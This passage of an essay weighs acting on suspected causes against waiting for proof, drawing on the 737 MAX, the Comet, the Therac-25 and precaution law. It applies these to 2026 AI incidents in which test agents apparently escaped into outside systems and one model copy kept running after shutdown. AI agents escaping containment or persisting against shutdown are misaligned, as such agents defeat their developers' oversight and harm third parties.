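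He thought the decisive question for preventive medicine was whether changing the working condition would change how often people fell ill. Explaining how it did so might take a great deal of research, and doctors would not always have to wait for it. One of his examples was a group of about a thousand workers and pensioners from the nickel refineries of South Wales. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer and 11 of cancer of the nasal sinuses. National death rates would have predicted about one death from lung cancer and a fraction of one from nasal sinus cancer. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, but no man who started work after certain changes at the refinery in 1923 had developed nasal cancer. Those changes were made long before anyone recognised the hazard.

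Investigators can know what would have prevented an AI incident without knowing why the model behaved as it did. Anthropic knew that closing the open internet connection would have prevented its incidents, even though it could not explain its models' biased reasoning.

At the end of the lecture, Hill argued for "differential standards before we convict". On relatively slight evidence, he would restrict a drug for morning sickness in pregnancy, because little harm would follow if the suspicion were wrong. On fair evidence, he would have a workplace replace an oil that probably caused cancer with one that did not. He wanted very strong evidence before making people burn a fuel they disliked at home, or give up cigarettes and fatty food, but even that evidence did not have to satisfy every critic. He said that all scientific work is incomplete, but that nobody is therefore free "to postpone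 the action that it appears to demand at a given time".

Phillips and Goodman (2004), in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, think this is the most valuable part of the lecture and that epidemiologists and other health researchers have mostly overlooked it. To them, its main lesson is that people should adopt a measure when its expected benefits exceed its costs, whether or not anyone has proved the link. They also point out that keeping things as they are is a decision. They don't credit Hill with modern decision theory, and they criticise his first example because he assumed that pregnant women would lose little without the drug. Officials could easily make the same mistake with AI, because they seldom rely on the products they restrict.

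### Precaution in law

Diplomats reached a similar position on the environment, where damage can become permanent before scientists prove its cause. Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is the best-known statement of the precautionary principle. Under it, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures" to protect the environment.

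Principle 15 rules out only one reason for delay, scientific uncertainty. A government can still decline to act because the damage would be minor or the measure too expensive. The principle also covers only the environment. Applied to AI, its reasoning would let a regulator reject a restriction because of its cost, but not merely because investigators had yet to prove the cause.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) extends the idea to human, animal and plant health, and gives officials guidance on using it. The Commission states that the absence of scientific proof of a cause-effect relationship should not justify inaction. Officials must first identify a possible harm and obtain as complete a scientific evaluation as the data allow. They then make a political decision about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They may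 do nothing, or choose a measure as mild as funding research or informing the public.

Any precaution officials adopt has to meet several conditions. It should be proportionate. A total ban is sometimes the only possible response, but officials should consider less restrictive alternatives that protect people equally well, and should not aim for zero risk. A precaution should also be comparable with measures already in force in similar areas where the data are complete. A regulator who only suspects that a chatbot harms children should therefore not treat it more harshly than a similar product whose harm researchers have measured. The Commission also asks officials to compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, and to treat comparable cases alike.

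Lastly, officials must review the measure as the science develops. The European Commission bases this review on new knowledge rather than a fixed schedule, so a precaution stays in place as long as the data remain inconclusive and the risk still seems too high. This works for a chemical that laboratories can keep testing, but less well for an AI incident whose logs no longer exist, because further research may never establish the cause.

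A European court tested these ideas in a case about animal feed. Farmers had long added low doses of antibiotics to feed to make animals grow faster. Many scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to people, making related medicines useless. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the EU's member governments, banned four of these additives. Pfizer Animal Health, the world's only producer of one of them, virginiamycin, sued.

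On 11 September 2002, the Court of First Instance upheld the EU's ban on the antibiotic additive virginiamycin. Pfizer had a strong argument, because the EU's own scientific committee had found too little evidence of a risk and had not recommended a ban. According to Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), which reprints the court's press release, nobody had proved the link between the additives and resistance in humans when the Council acted. The court held that the Council could depart from the committee's opinion if it properly examined all the relevant evidence, including the committee's reasoning.

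The judgment also requires a minimum of evidence. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, quotes the court's rule that a preventive measure cannot rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". The Council met this standard because it could rely on several studies, including one in live rats. It did not have to wait for the harm to appear, since waiting would defeat the purpose of precaution. The court also gave weight to resistance being virtually irreversible.

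Some suspicions about AI in 2026 would probably pass this test. For example, the suspicion about flawed training tasks is more than conjecture because Anthropic's experiment with such tasks supports it. A worry that nobody has tested or observed in any form would fail.

These conditions still leave officials considerable discretion. The court mostly checked whether the Council had made an obvious error, and did not choose between the rival scientific views. Majone (2002), a critic, calls the precautionary approach "deeply ambiguous" and notes that even the Commission admits governments may use it to disguise protectionism. A similar abuse is possible in AI, where a large developer might welcome an expensive precaution because its smaller rivals could not afford it.

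### The action threshold

Hill gave examples of his graded standard but no way to calculate it. The simple version of the action threshold, a measure's cost divided by the harm it would prevent, is a start. But most measures prevent only part of the harm, so a fuller version needs four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the suspected cause is real.
- *L* is the yearly loss if the cause is real and everyone ignores it.
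- *e* is the share of that loss that the measure would prevent.
- *C* is the yearly cost of the measure, including any harm that it does.

If nobody acts, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If somebody adopts the measure, the expected loss falls to *p* × (1 − *e*) × *L*, but they also pay *C*. The measure is worthwhile when the reduction in expected loss is greater than the cost:

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

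Dividing both sides by *e* × *L* gives the action threshold, so the measure is worth adopting if *p* is greater than *C* / (*e* × *L*).

Suppose a company suspects a flaw in how it trains its agents. If the suspicion is right, break-ins will cost €400 million a year. Isolating the agents' test computers would prevent half of those losses and cost €20 million a year, so it is worth doing if the suspicion has more than a 20 / (0.5 × 400), or 10%, chance of being right. If the company puts that chance at 20%, isolation prevents an expected €40 million of losses a year, for a net gain of €20 million, even though the suspicion has an 80% chance of being wrong.

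The table adds two other measures with invented figures. All amounts are in millions of euros a year, and *L* is 400 throughout.

| Measure | Cost (*C*) | Share of loss prevented (*e*) | Action threshold | Net gain if *p* = 20% | Net gain if *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | 4 | 0.2 | 5% | 12 | 36 |
| Isolated test computers | 20 | 0.5 | 10% | 20 | 80 |
| Suspending the agents | 150 | 0.9 | 42% | −78 | 30 |

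The thresholds match Hill's graded standard, because the most expensive measure needs the strongest evidence. They also show why the Commission asks officials to look for less restrictive alternatives. At a probability of 50%, suspension is better than doing nothing but much worse than isolation. If the company must choose between isolation and suspension, suspension is better only when the probability is above about 81%.

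Nobody can measure *p* precisely for an AI incident, but people can often agree on a response without agreeing on the probability. If one engineer puts *p* at 12% and another at 40%, both should support isolating the computers and oppose suspending the agents. The size of the loss can be a bigger problem. Because the formula only multiplies and adds, it treats a small chance of an enormous loss like a large chance of a moderate one, yet many people would give up more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster from which nobody could recover. The formula also compares acting now with never acting, so it leaves out the value of waiting to learn more.

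### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX belonging to Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. Suspicion soon fell on MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the sensor had given a false reading.

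The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), issued an emergency directive on 7 November. As FlightGlobal reported, the directive warned that a faulty sensor could push the nose down and required airlines to tell pilots how to recover, but did not mention MCAS. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software.

On 3 December the FAA completed an estimate of the risk, which the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described in its 2020 final report on the aircraft. The FAA's analysts projected that without a repair to MCAS, a fleet they expected to reach 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people. That is about one crash every two years, even with the emergency directive in force.

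The committee accused the FAA of gambling with the public's safety. The projection supports that accusation less than it seems to, because the fleet was still small and the FAA expected Boeing to have a repair by July 2019. If a fleet of 4,800 would have one crash every two years, the 387 aircraft in the fleet by March 2019 would have one about every 25 years. The chance of a crash in the seven months before the repair would be about 2%. Grounding hundreds of airliners for that long would have been very expensive, and on these figures the risk might not have met the action threshold. Boeing told FlightGlobal that the steps it and the FAA took were fully consistent with the analysis.

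The larger mistake was the FAA analysts' assumption that only one crew in a hundred would fail to respond correctly when MCAS misfired. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic", and the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. MCAS had also misfired on two real flights. One Lion Air crew landed safely, and the next day a different crew met the same fault in the same aircraft and crashed. Two flights are very little evidence, but they fit badly with a failure rate of 1%. If half of all crews failed and the rest of the analysis stayed the same, the expected number of crashes before July would rise from about 0.02 to about one.

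When the committee later asked the head of the FAA, Steve Dickson, why it had not grounded the aircraft, he replied that "we really didn't know what the root cause of the accident" was. Dickson, who had joined the agency only after both crashes, gave a different account in writing. He said that the FAA had known after the first accident that a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down, and had already decided to require a new design. Investigators took a year to complete their analysis of the crash, but within weeks the FAA knew a few links in the chain of causes, which Hill said may be enough to act on.

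Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft before the second crash. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX came down six minutes after takeoff. All 157 people on board died, as JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) recounts. This time the cause really was unproven, because nobody yet knew whether MCAS had misfired again. Regulators responded at different speeds:

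- **11 March:** China's regulator grounded the aircraft, the first to do so. The FAA told other countries that the aircraft could continue to fly, because it had no data "to draw any conclusions or take any actions".
- **By 12 March:** Regulators in Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Malaysia, Mongolia, Oman and Singapore had also grounded it.
- **13 March:** Canada grounded the aircraft, and the United States followed later that day. The FAA had completed a new risk analysis the day before.

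The first regulators to ground the aircraft did not know why the second crash had happened. They knew that two aircraft of a new model had crashed within five months, each shortly after takeoff, and that the fault suspected in the first crash had not been fixed. That made a shared cause quite likely, and grounding the fleet for a few days while investigators looked for more data would do little harm compared with a third crash. The investigations later found that MCAS had caused both aircraft to dive.

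The 737 MAX is a strong example of the harm that delay can cause. But it is famous partly because the suspicion proved correct, so it cannot be used to estimate how often regulators who act this quickly are wrong.

### The argument applied to AI

The International AI Safety Report calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". A large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio first published the full report in January 2025. AI can improve faster than researchers can study its risks. If governments act early on limited evidence, their measures may be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk at all. The report describes some ways of easing the dilemma, such as agreeing in advance which new evidence will trigger which safeguard, or requiring developers to show that a model is safe before they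 release it, but it does not conclude that governments should always act early.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much proof can prevent that proof from being found. It gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users after its launch in February 2023. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report, so outside researchers could not learn which decisions had led to the behaviour. If regulators may act only on a proven cause, a company that fears regulation has a reason to leave the cause unproven. The events of 2026 partly support this. OpenAI and Anthropic published a good deal about their incidents, but only after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

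The existing evidence is also uneven. Researchers can count a chatbot's offensive answers more easily than they can measure slow effects on society, and a system can work well for years before it fails badly. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. They also compare recent calls for "evidence-based" AI policy with arguments against regulating tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels around 1990. They quote three passages without naming the speakers, and it is hard to guess which one is about AI.

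The comparison shows that people with something to lose have misused demands for evidence. It cannot show that AI is as dangerous as tobacco, since someone who correctly rejected a baseless fear could have used the same words. The two camps are also sometimes closer than the paper's tone suggests. Bommasani and colleagues, whose article is one of its main targets, ask for a high standard of evidence when a policy is "highly committal", and Hill asked for much the same. The first priority for Casper and colleagues is also fairly modest, because they want rules that help people find and study risks. Their argument is strongest for disclosure and record-keeping, and much weaker for restricting a product on suspicion.

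After July 2026 some people called the Hugging Face intrusion a warning shot, meaning an event that did limited damage but showed what a worse one might look like. In the formula, this is a claim about *L*. The loss that matters is the one a repeat could cause, since the next agents may be more capable or may break into a hospital. A regulator who counted only what the agents took in July would find few measures worth taking. This reasoning is sound if there is some evidence for the larger loss. Without that evidence, it can justify almost any measure, because one can always imagine a worse event.

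The warnings OpenAI's staff received in May and June provide a more practical case for acting early. Nobody could have explained the agents' behaviour at that point, but pausing one test for a few days would have caused very little disruption, so even a small chance of a serious breach would have justified it. OpenAI in effect adopted this reasoning in its later 30-minute rule for severe alerts.

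### Does precaution forbid everything?

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made the best-known objection to the precautionary principle in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005). He mainly criticizes strong versions, which call for regulation whenever an activity might be dangerous, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. Regulation has dangers too. Keeping a new drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but leaves their disease untreated. Sunstein argues that the strong principle, applied evenly, forbids both approving the drug and withholding it. He thinks people overlook this because they notice some risks and neglect others. He accepts weak versions like Principle 15, but thinks they add little to what governments already accepted.

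Precautions against AI incidents can create risks of their own. Stopping security tests prevents agents from escaping during them, but the developer knows less about what its models can do before it releases them. Barring minors from companion chatbots might protect one teenager and isolate another who has nobody else to talk to.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answers by limiting the principle to certain cases. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he borrows conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. Gardiner argues that it makes sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad when nobody has reliable probabilities, people care little about what they might gain beyond the safe option, and the other options could end in an unacceptable outcome. He adds that the threatened outcome must be realistic. This version does not forbid everything, but it would settle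 few disputes over AI incidents. The intrusion at Hugging Face was not a catastrophe, and many people care a great deal about the medicines and other benefits they expect from AI.

Daniel Steel, also a philosopher, gives a broader reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). Steel points out that any usable version of the principle has to specify how serious the harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what precaution follows. Officials can then apply the same standard to the precaution itself. If there is equally good evidence that the precaution would cause equally serious harm, officials cannot use the principle to justify it and must look for another. Among the precautions that pass, they should prefer the one with the fewest bad effects.

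Cutting a test computer off from the internet is easy to justify, because nobody has comparable evidence that doing so causes serious harm. A ban on companion chatbots for minors is harder to defend. If the case for the ban rests on a few tragic transcripts, then by the same standard a few credible accounts of teenagers whom a chatbot helped through a crisis could count against it, and legislators would have to choose a milder rule or find better evidence.

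Steel also denies that the weak principle is trivial, because a rule against waiting for certainty matters whenever officials wait for it, as in the FAA's notice of 11 March 2019. The action threshold avoids Sunstein's paradox in a different way, by counting the harm a measure does as part of its cost. Sunstein, who favours cost-benefit analysis, could accept it. His objection does defeat a rule that would restrict AI systems until someone proves them harmless. Phillips and Goodman also reject that rule, because it repeats the mistake of waiting for proof and only changes which side must supply it.

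## The case for establishing the cause first

Under the action threshold, a measure aimed at the wrong cause is counted only as wasted money. People who want investigators to establish the cause first think it does more damage. While engineers repair the wrong part, they have less time to find the one that failed. When they finish, operators and regulators tend to believe the problem is over, so they return to normal use and explain away new signs of trouble. The search for the real cause may then stop. On this view, a wrong remedy can be worse than none, because people stay careful when they know the problem isn't fixed.

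### The de Havilland Comet

In May 1952 the Comet, built by the British company de Havilland, became the first jet airliner in scheduled passenger service. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time, so its cabin had to withstand a pressure difference about 50% greater than usual. On 10 January 1954 a Comet belonging to the airline BOAC broke up about 20 minutes after leaving Rome and fell into the sea near Elba, killing all 35 people on board.

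BOAC stopped its Comet passenger flights at once, although the government had not withdrawn the aircraft's certificate. Most of the wreckage was on the seabed, so a committee of engineers from the airline, the manufacturer and the Air Registration Board, which set technical standards for British aircraft, had to work from a list of possible causes. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), the list included violent vibration of the control surfaces, unusually strong gusts, faults in the flying controls, metal fatigue, a failed window panel and an engine fire. The committee thought fire was the most likely cause.

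Engineers then modified the aircraft to guard against all of these. They fitted steel plate around parts of the engines in case a turbine blade broke loose, though de Havilland had no record of a blade failing in that type of engine. According to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, the changes were to areas "believed to have been the origin of the yet-unknown failure".

The committee considered metal fatigue, the weakening of metal under repeated loads, but mainly in the wing. The cabin seemed safe because de Havilland had pressurised a test section about 18,000 times in 1953 before it cracked, while the aircraft lost near Elba had made only 1,290 pressurised flights.

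Lord Brabazon, who chaired the Air Registration Board, told the minister that the modifications covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested" as a likely cause. A second advisory body, the Air Safety Board, acknowledged that nobody had found a satisfactory cause and noted that the crash might share a cause with the loss of another Comet in a storm near Calcutta in 1953. But it saw no justification for special restrictions, and Comets began carrying passengers again on 23 March. Sixteen days later another one crashed near Naples, at about the same height and the same time after leaving Rome. BOAC stopped its flights again, and within days the minister withdrew the certificate from every Comet.

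The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, now took over the investigation. On 18 April its director decided to test a complete cabin for fatigue. Researchers put a Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly pumped more water into the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of flight. If they had used air, the cabin would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence of where the failure began. This aircraft had already made 1,230 flights. Its cabin failed after the equivalent of 1,830 more, and the failure started at the corner of a window. One researcher estimated that the total of 3,060 corresponded to about 2,500 flights in service, because the tank could not reproduce every strain.

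Measurements then showed that the stress near the window corners was much higher than the designers had believed. In August an Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof from the Elba aircraft, and the researchers saw that the first fracture had begun there, beside a window. The fire had started after the aircraft broke up. De Havilland's 1953 test had been misleading, at least partly because the company had earlier pumped the same section up to twice its normal pressure. This had permanently stretched the metal at the most stressed points, making it more resistant to fatigue than the cabins passengers flew in.

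The committee's only change specifically against fatigue was to the wing, so the modifications left the fatal weakness in place. They also gave the minister's advisers a reason to recommend flying again. Nobody would have chosen the real remedy on a guess, because the original Comets could not return to airline service without "extensive and costly modifications", according to Hansard (1955), the record of Parliament's debates.

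It is less clear that a longer wait after Elba would have prevented the second crash. The researchers had the tank test result by early July, less than 12 weeks after they decided on the test, and BOAC's fleet had already been out of service for ten weeks when flights resumed in March. A test begun in January might therefore have given the answer by April. But the researchers turned to the cabin largely because the second accident was so like the first, and because it happened despite modifications that seemed to rule out many other causes. Officials had also underestimated what they could learn by waiting, since the navy later recovered far more of the wreckage than anyone expected in March.

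### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation, using either electrons or X-rays. X-rays required a beam current about 100 times greater than electrons did, and a turntable moved the equipment that made each treatment safe into the beam. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive a concentrated beam. An earlier model had used independent circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied mostly on software.

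*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. After the first, in Georgia, AECL's engineers told the hospital that the fault its physicist suspected was impossible. The second was in Hamilton, Ontario, on 26 July 1985. The machine kept stopping and showing that it had delivered no dose, and the operator kept pressing the key to proceed, which was standard practice. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a normal single dose.

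AECL could not reproduce the fault. It suspected that a small switch, one of three that told the computer where the turntable was, had failed for a moment. Its tests of the switch were inconclusive, and it told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not "be firm on the exact cause". It nevertheless redesigned the switch system so that one failed switch would no longer matter, and told hospitals that the new arrangement was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. Hospitals returned to their normal procedures, and four more overdoses followed:

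- **December 1985, Yakima, Washington:** A woman developed a striped burn on her hip. The staff considered her chemotherapy and even X-rayed her heating pad. AECL wrote that its machine could not have caused the burn, and the hospital recorded the cause as unknown.
- **21 March 1986, Tyler, Texas:** A man received an overdose in less than a second and died five months later. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault and suggested an electrical problem. An independent firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April.
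- **11 April 1986, Tyler:** A second man received an overdose and died three weeks later. The hospital's physicist and the operator then worked out what had happened. If an operator chose X-rays by mistake and corrected this to electrons within about eight seconds, the turntable moved to the position for electrons but the beam stayed at the setting for X-rays.
- **17 January 1987, Yakima:** A man due to receive 86 rads may have received 8,000 to 10,000. This time the fault was a counter in the software that returned to zero on every 256th pass. At zero, the program skipped its check of the turntable. The man, who already had terminal cancer, died in April of complications related to the overdose.

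The first Yakima case is the clearest evidence of false confidence. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed in an overdose because AECL had added safety devices, and quoted the company's figure. The patient was burned and the machine was the obvious possible cause, but the staff dismissed it because AECL had repaired a part that nobody had shown to be faulty.

According to Leveson and Turner, one of the serious mistakes in the Therac-25 case was that people believed, without enough evidence, that they had found the cause of an accident, and did not examine everything that might have contributed. They think software probably caused the Hamilton overdose, though nobody can now tell which error was responsible.

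Still, redesigning the switch was reasonable, because AECL's investigation had found weaknesses in how the machine sensed the turntable's position. The damage came from what the company told its customers. If it had told hospitals that the cause was unknown and that they should stop treatment and call at the first sign of a burn, the same repair would probably have done no harm.

Finding a cause also did not make the machine safe. After the second Tyler accident, AECL knew which error had killed two patients and told hospitals to disable the key operators used to make the correction that triggered it. A different error caused the overdose of January 1987. According to an AECL manager, the broader changes the company had planned after Tyler would have prevented that overdose. Nine months after Tyler, no hospital had them because the FDA and AECL were still exchanging drafts of the plan.

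### What waiting is worth

The action threshold also leaves out the value of waiting for an investigation, which may show that a measure is unnecessary. The company in the earlier example sees a 20% chance of a flaw in how it trains its agents. Isolating its test computers for a year would gain it €180 million after costs if the suspicion is right and lose it €20 million if it is wrong, so the expected value is still €20 million.

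Now suppose an investigation is certain to settle the question in three months. If the company waits, it has no protection during that time, and it then isolates the computers for the remaining nine months only if the suspicion is right. Isolating them in that case is worth 0.75 × €180 million, or €135 million. There is a 20% chance that the suspicion is right, so waiting is worth €27 million, which is €7 million more than acting at once.

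The table adds two other possibilities, with all amounts in millions of euros.

| Choice | If the suspicion is right (20%) | If it is wrong (80%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate now, for the whole year | 180 | −20 | 20 |
| Wait three months; the investigation succeeds | 135 | 0 | 27 |
| Wait three months; the investigation fails and the company isolates anyway | 135 | −15 | 15 |
| Isolate now, and stop after three months if the investigation clears the suspect | 180 | −5 | 32 |

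Real investigations can fail. If *s* is the chance of success, and the company isolates the computers after a failure, waiting is worth 27 × *s* + 15 × (1 − *s*), or 15 + 12 × *s*. This is greater than 20 only if *s* is more than 5/12, or about 42%. Investigations of AI incidents may or may not succeed that often.

The case for waiting also depends on the other figures. Even if the investigation is certain to succeed, waiting is better only if the company thinks its suspicion is less than about 31% likely to be right. At 50%, waiting is worth €67.5 million and acting now is worth €80 million. At the original 20%, waiting is better only if the investigation finishes within about five months, because there is no protection in the meantime.

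The last row of the table is a bigger problem for the view. A company that acts now, keeps investigating and drops the measure if the suspicion proves wrong ends up €5 million better off than one that waits, whatever the investigation's chance of success. Waiting is better only when the measure is hard to undo or would interfere with the investigation. For example, if the company had to spend the whole €20 million on new equipment at the start, stopping early would save nothing. Waiting would then be worth €26 million if the investigation were certain to succeed, compared with €20 million for acting. The investigation would need about a 63% chance of success to justify the wait.

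These calculations assume that a company keeps investigating after it acts early. If the suspicion is wrong, another flaw caused the break-ins. If that flaw does just as much damage and has an equally effective remedy at the same price, finding it after three months would be worth another 0.8 × 135, or €108 million. A company that isolates its computers, declares the problem solved and stops investigating therefore gives up far more than it could lose by paying for an unnecessary measure. AECL made roughly this mistake after Hamilton. A company can avoid it by continuing to investigate, whether or not it has already acted.

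### Evidence-based AI policy

Most scholars who ask for more evidence in AI policy do not want governments simply to wait for it. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) argues that policy should draw on scientific evidence and also help to produce it. Where experts disagree about a kind of risk, it calls on policymakers to look for ways to produce evidence faster. *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, an account of the article by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, adds that governments should help scientists form a consensus, including on what remains uncertain. It says this is likely to be difficult because the field is so divided.

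Evidence in this sense is broader than proof of what caused a past harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts as evidence simulations, adversarial tests (in which experts try to make a system fail) and experience with earlier technologies. Anthropic's experiment with flawed training tasks would also count. A regulator could therefore meet this standard before anyone had explained a particular incident. The report also stresses that good rules are easier to make in certain early periods.

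Casper and colleagues, who criticize such calls, also want rules that produce evidence. They set out 15 goals for these rules and conclude that the EU, the United States, China and four other countries could all do much more to meet them. The two sides are more likely to disagree over how much evidence a government needs before it restricts a product.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan set a higher bar for restrictions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published in 2026. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it has three features:

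- It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible, as when a government restricts a company's model because criminals might misuse it.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration.

An intervention needs stronger justification the more of these features it has. Kapoor and Narayanan do not rule out precaution, but they think milder alternatives make it harder to justify. Their main historical example is encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them. The US government once restricted its export and proposed giving itself a way into private communications. Courts and later administrations undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan also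 worry that restrictions on AI would have to become steadily harsher, because rivals can match the most advanced models within months.

They support other kinds of early action. They want governments to invest now in finding weaknesses in the computer systems of hospitals, schools and power grids, and in screening orders for synthetic DNA. They see voluntary testing of models before release as a fairly mild step that could give defenders time to prepare, and they accept that restricting access to advanced models may help in the short run.

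Their essay is mainly about people misusing AI, and it does not discuss what to do in the weeks after an incident. Its criteria fit some incidents better than others. By those criteria, a rule that limited OpenAI's own security tests after July 2026 would have been much less extraordinary than one that stopped every developer from releasing a capable model, because it would have responded to harm that had already happened and applied to the company that ran the tests.

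Kate Klonick, a law professor, applies the argument about wrong remedies to the intrusion at Hugging Face. On 22 July, the day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and to be able to shut down their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, Klonick (2026) objects that a kill switch is a remedy for a machine that is too powerful, which was how OpenAI had presented the problem. She argues that the real problem was a company that had turned off its own safeguards and contained its tests badly. She adds that a poor rule is hard to replace, citing website cookie notices, which have survived although they do little good.

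Klonick is right that the bill came before anyone could have known what had gone wrong. But she is just as sure of the cause in her own article, which appeared on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's technical report. She writes that the models escaped "because someone left the door open". Later evidence showed that this was one part of the cause and the models' own behaviour was another. The kill switch was at least partly relevant too, since OpenAI found a copy of a model still running several days after it thought it had stopped them all. Klonick asks for mandatory incident reports, independent audits, security standards for internal tests and liability for harm to third parties, and most of these would be useful even if she had misjudged the cause.

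### Stopping and restarting

The Comet and the Therac-25 are poor support for keeping a product in use until investigators have finished. In both cases people kept using a dangerous machine while nobody knew what was wrong with it. The remedies failed both because they came too early and because they were too weak for the danger. A hospital that switched off its Therac-25 in August 1985 would also have been acting on an unproven cause, but it would have protected its patients from the machine.

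BOAC stopped flying its Comets twice without knowing why they had crashed, and it was right both times. The fatal decision was to resume flights after the first stop. If the minister had required an established cause before flights could resume, the Comet lost near Naples would have stayed on the ground. But if BOAC had required one before it stopped flying in January, passengers would have boarded Comets for another ten weeks. Requiring proof of the cause before giving the all-clear saves lives, but requiring it before taking the first precaution can lead to deaths. After the second 737 MAX crash, the FAA required such proof before it would ground the plane.

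The AI incidents of 2026 partly fit this pattern. In its first account of its security tests, Anthropic suggested that a simple repair might be enough, much as AECL did with its theory about the switch. But Anthropic had already stopped the tests, and it kept investigating. OpenAI's case is closer to the Comet's, since its agents escaped again after the company had resumed. But by then OpenAI had published a detailed explanation of the first escape, so a lack of explanation was not the main problem.

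Demanding a proven cause before every restart would go too far, though, because some causes are never found. The Royal Aircraft Establishment had too little wreckage to form a definite opinion on the Naples crash, though fatigue seemed to fit. Keeping a system out of use can also do harm. In February 1987, the FDA had AECL advise hospitals to stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment, with an exception for patients whose need outweighed the risk. In August, the FDA still could not be certain that AECL had found every software error, but it let the machines return because AECL was adding hardware that would cut off a dangerous beam whichever error had produced it.

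## The case for measures that work whatever the cause

A cause-independent measure is a safeguard that reduces harm under every leading explanation of an incident. The hardware that AECL added to the Therac-25 in 1987 is an example. People who favour such measures think that a company or regulator can often adopt them while investigators are still debating the cause.

A safeguard against several possible causes usually works less well against the actual cause than a repair designed for it. The choice between them depends on how sure people are of the cause and how much less effective the general safeguard is.

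### Containment or a targeted fix

Suppose investigators have two explanations for an incident, A and B, and one of them is right. If the company does nothing, it expects to lose €100 million. A fix for A would prevent 90% of that loss if A is right and none of it if B is right. A fix for B would do the reverse. Containment, which limits the damage after something has gone wrong, would prevent 50% of the loss whichever explanation is right. All three measures cost the same, and for now the company can afford only one.

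If *p* is the probability that A is right, the fix for A saves an expected €90 million × *p*, and containment saves €50 million. The fix is better only if *p* is greater than 50/90, or about 56%. The same threshold applies to B, so containment is the best single choice unless one explanation is more than about 56% likely. At even odds, either fix saves an expected €45 million, which is €5 million less than containment.

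With two explanations, containment is the best choice only if A is between 44% and 56% likely. It is more often the best choice when there are more explanations. With five, the threshold is still 56%, but early in an investigation one explanation would rarely be that likely. A weak safeguard, however, may never be the best choice. If containment removed only 40% of the loss, the threshold would fall to 44%, and containment would never be best with two explanations because one of them is always at least 50% likely.

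Companies can often afford more than one measure. The table shows the loss, in millions of euros, that each combination removes. It allows for the possibility that the real cause is something nobody has thought of, and it assumes that containment halves any loss that remains after the fixes.

| Measures | If A is right | If B is right | If neither is right | Average if A and B are each 50% likely | Average if A and B are each 40% likely and neither is 20% likely |
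|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix for A | 90 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 36 |
| Containment | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Both fixes | 90 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 72 |
| Both fixes and containment | 95 | 95 | 50 | 95 | 86 |

If the company is certain that A and B are the only possible causes, it should usually fix both, and containment adds only €5 million in value. If there is a 20% chance that neither is the cause, containment adds €14 million. Much of its value therefore comes from protecting people when the cause is something the company hasn't identified.

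The Comet's engineers had no such protection in 1954. Their modifications correspond to "both fixes" in the table, but the real cause was something else, and nothing on board could limit the damage. Sixty years later, engineers faced a similar problem, but this time they could contain the failure inside a box.

### The Boeing 787 batteries

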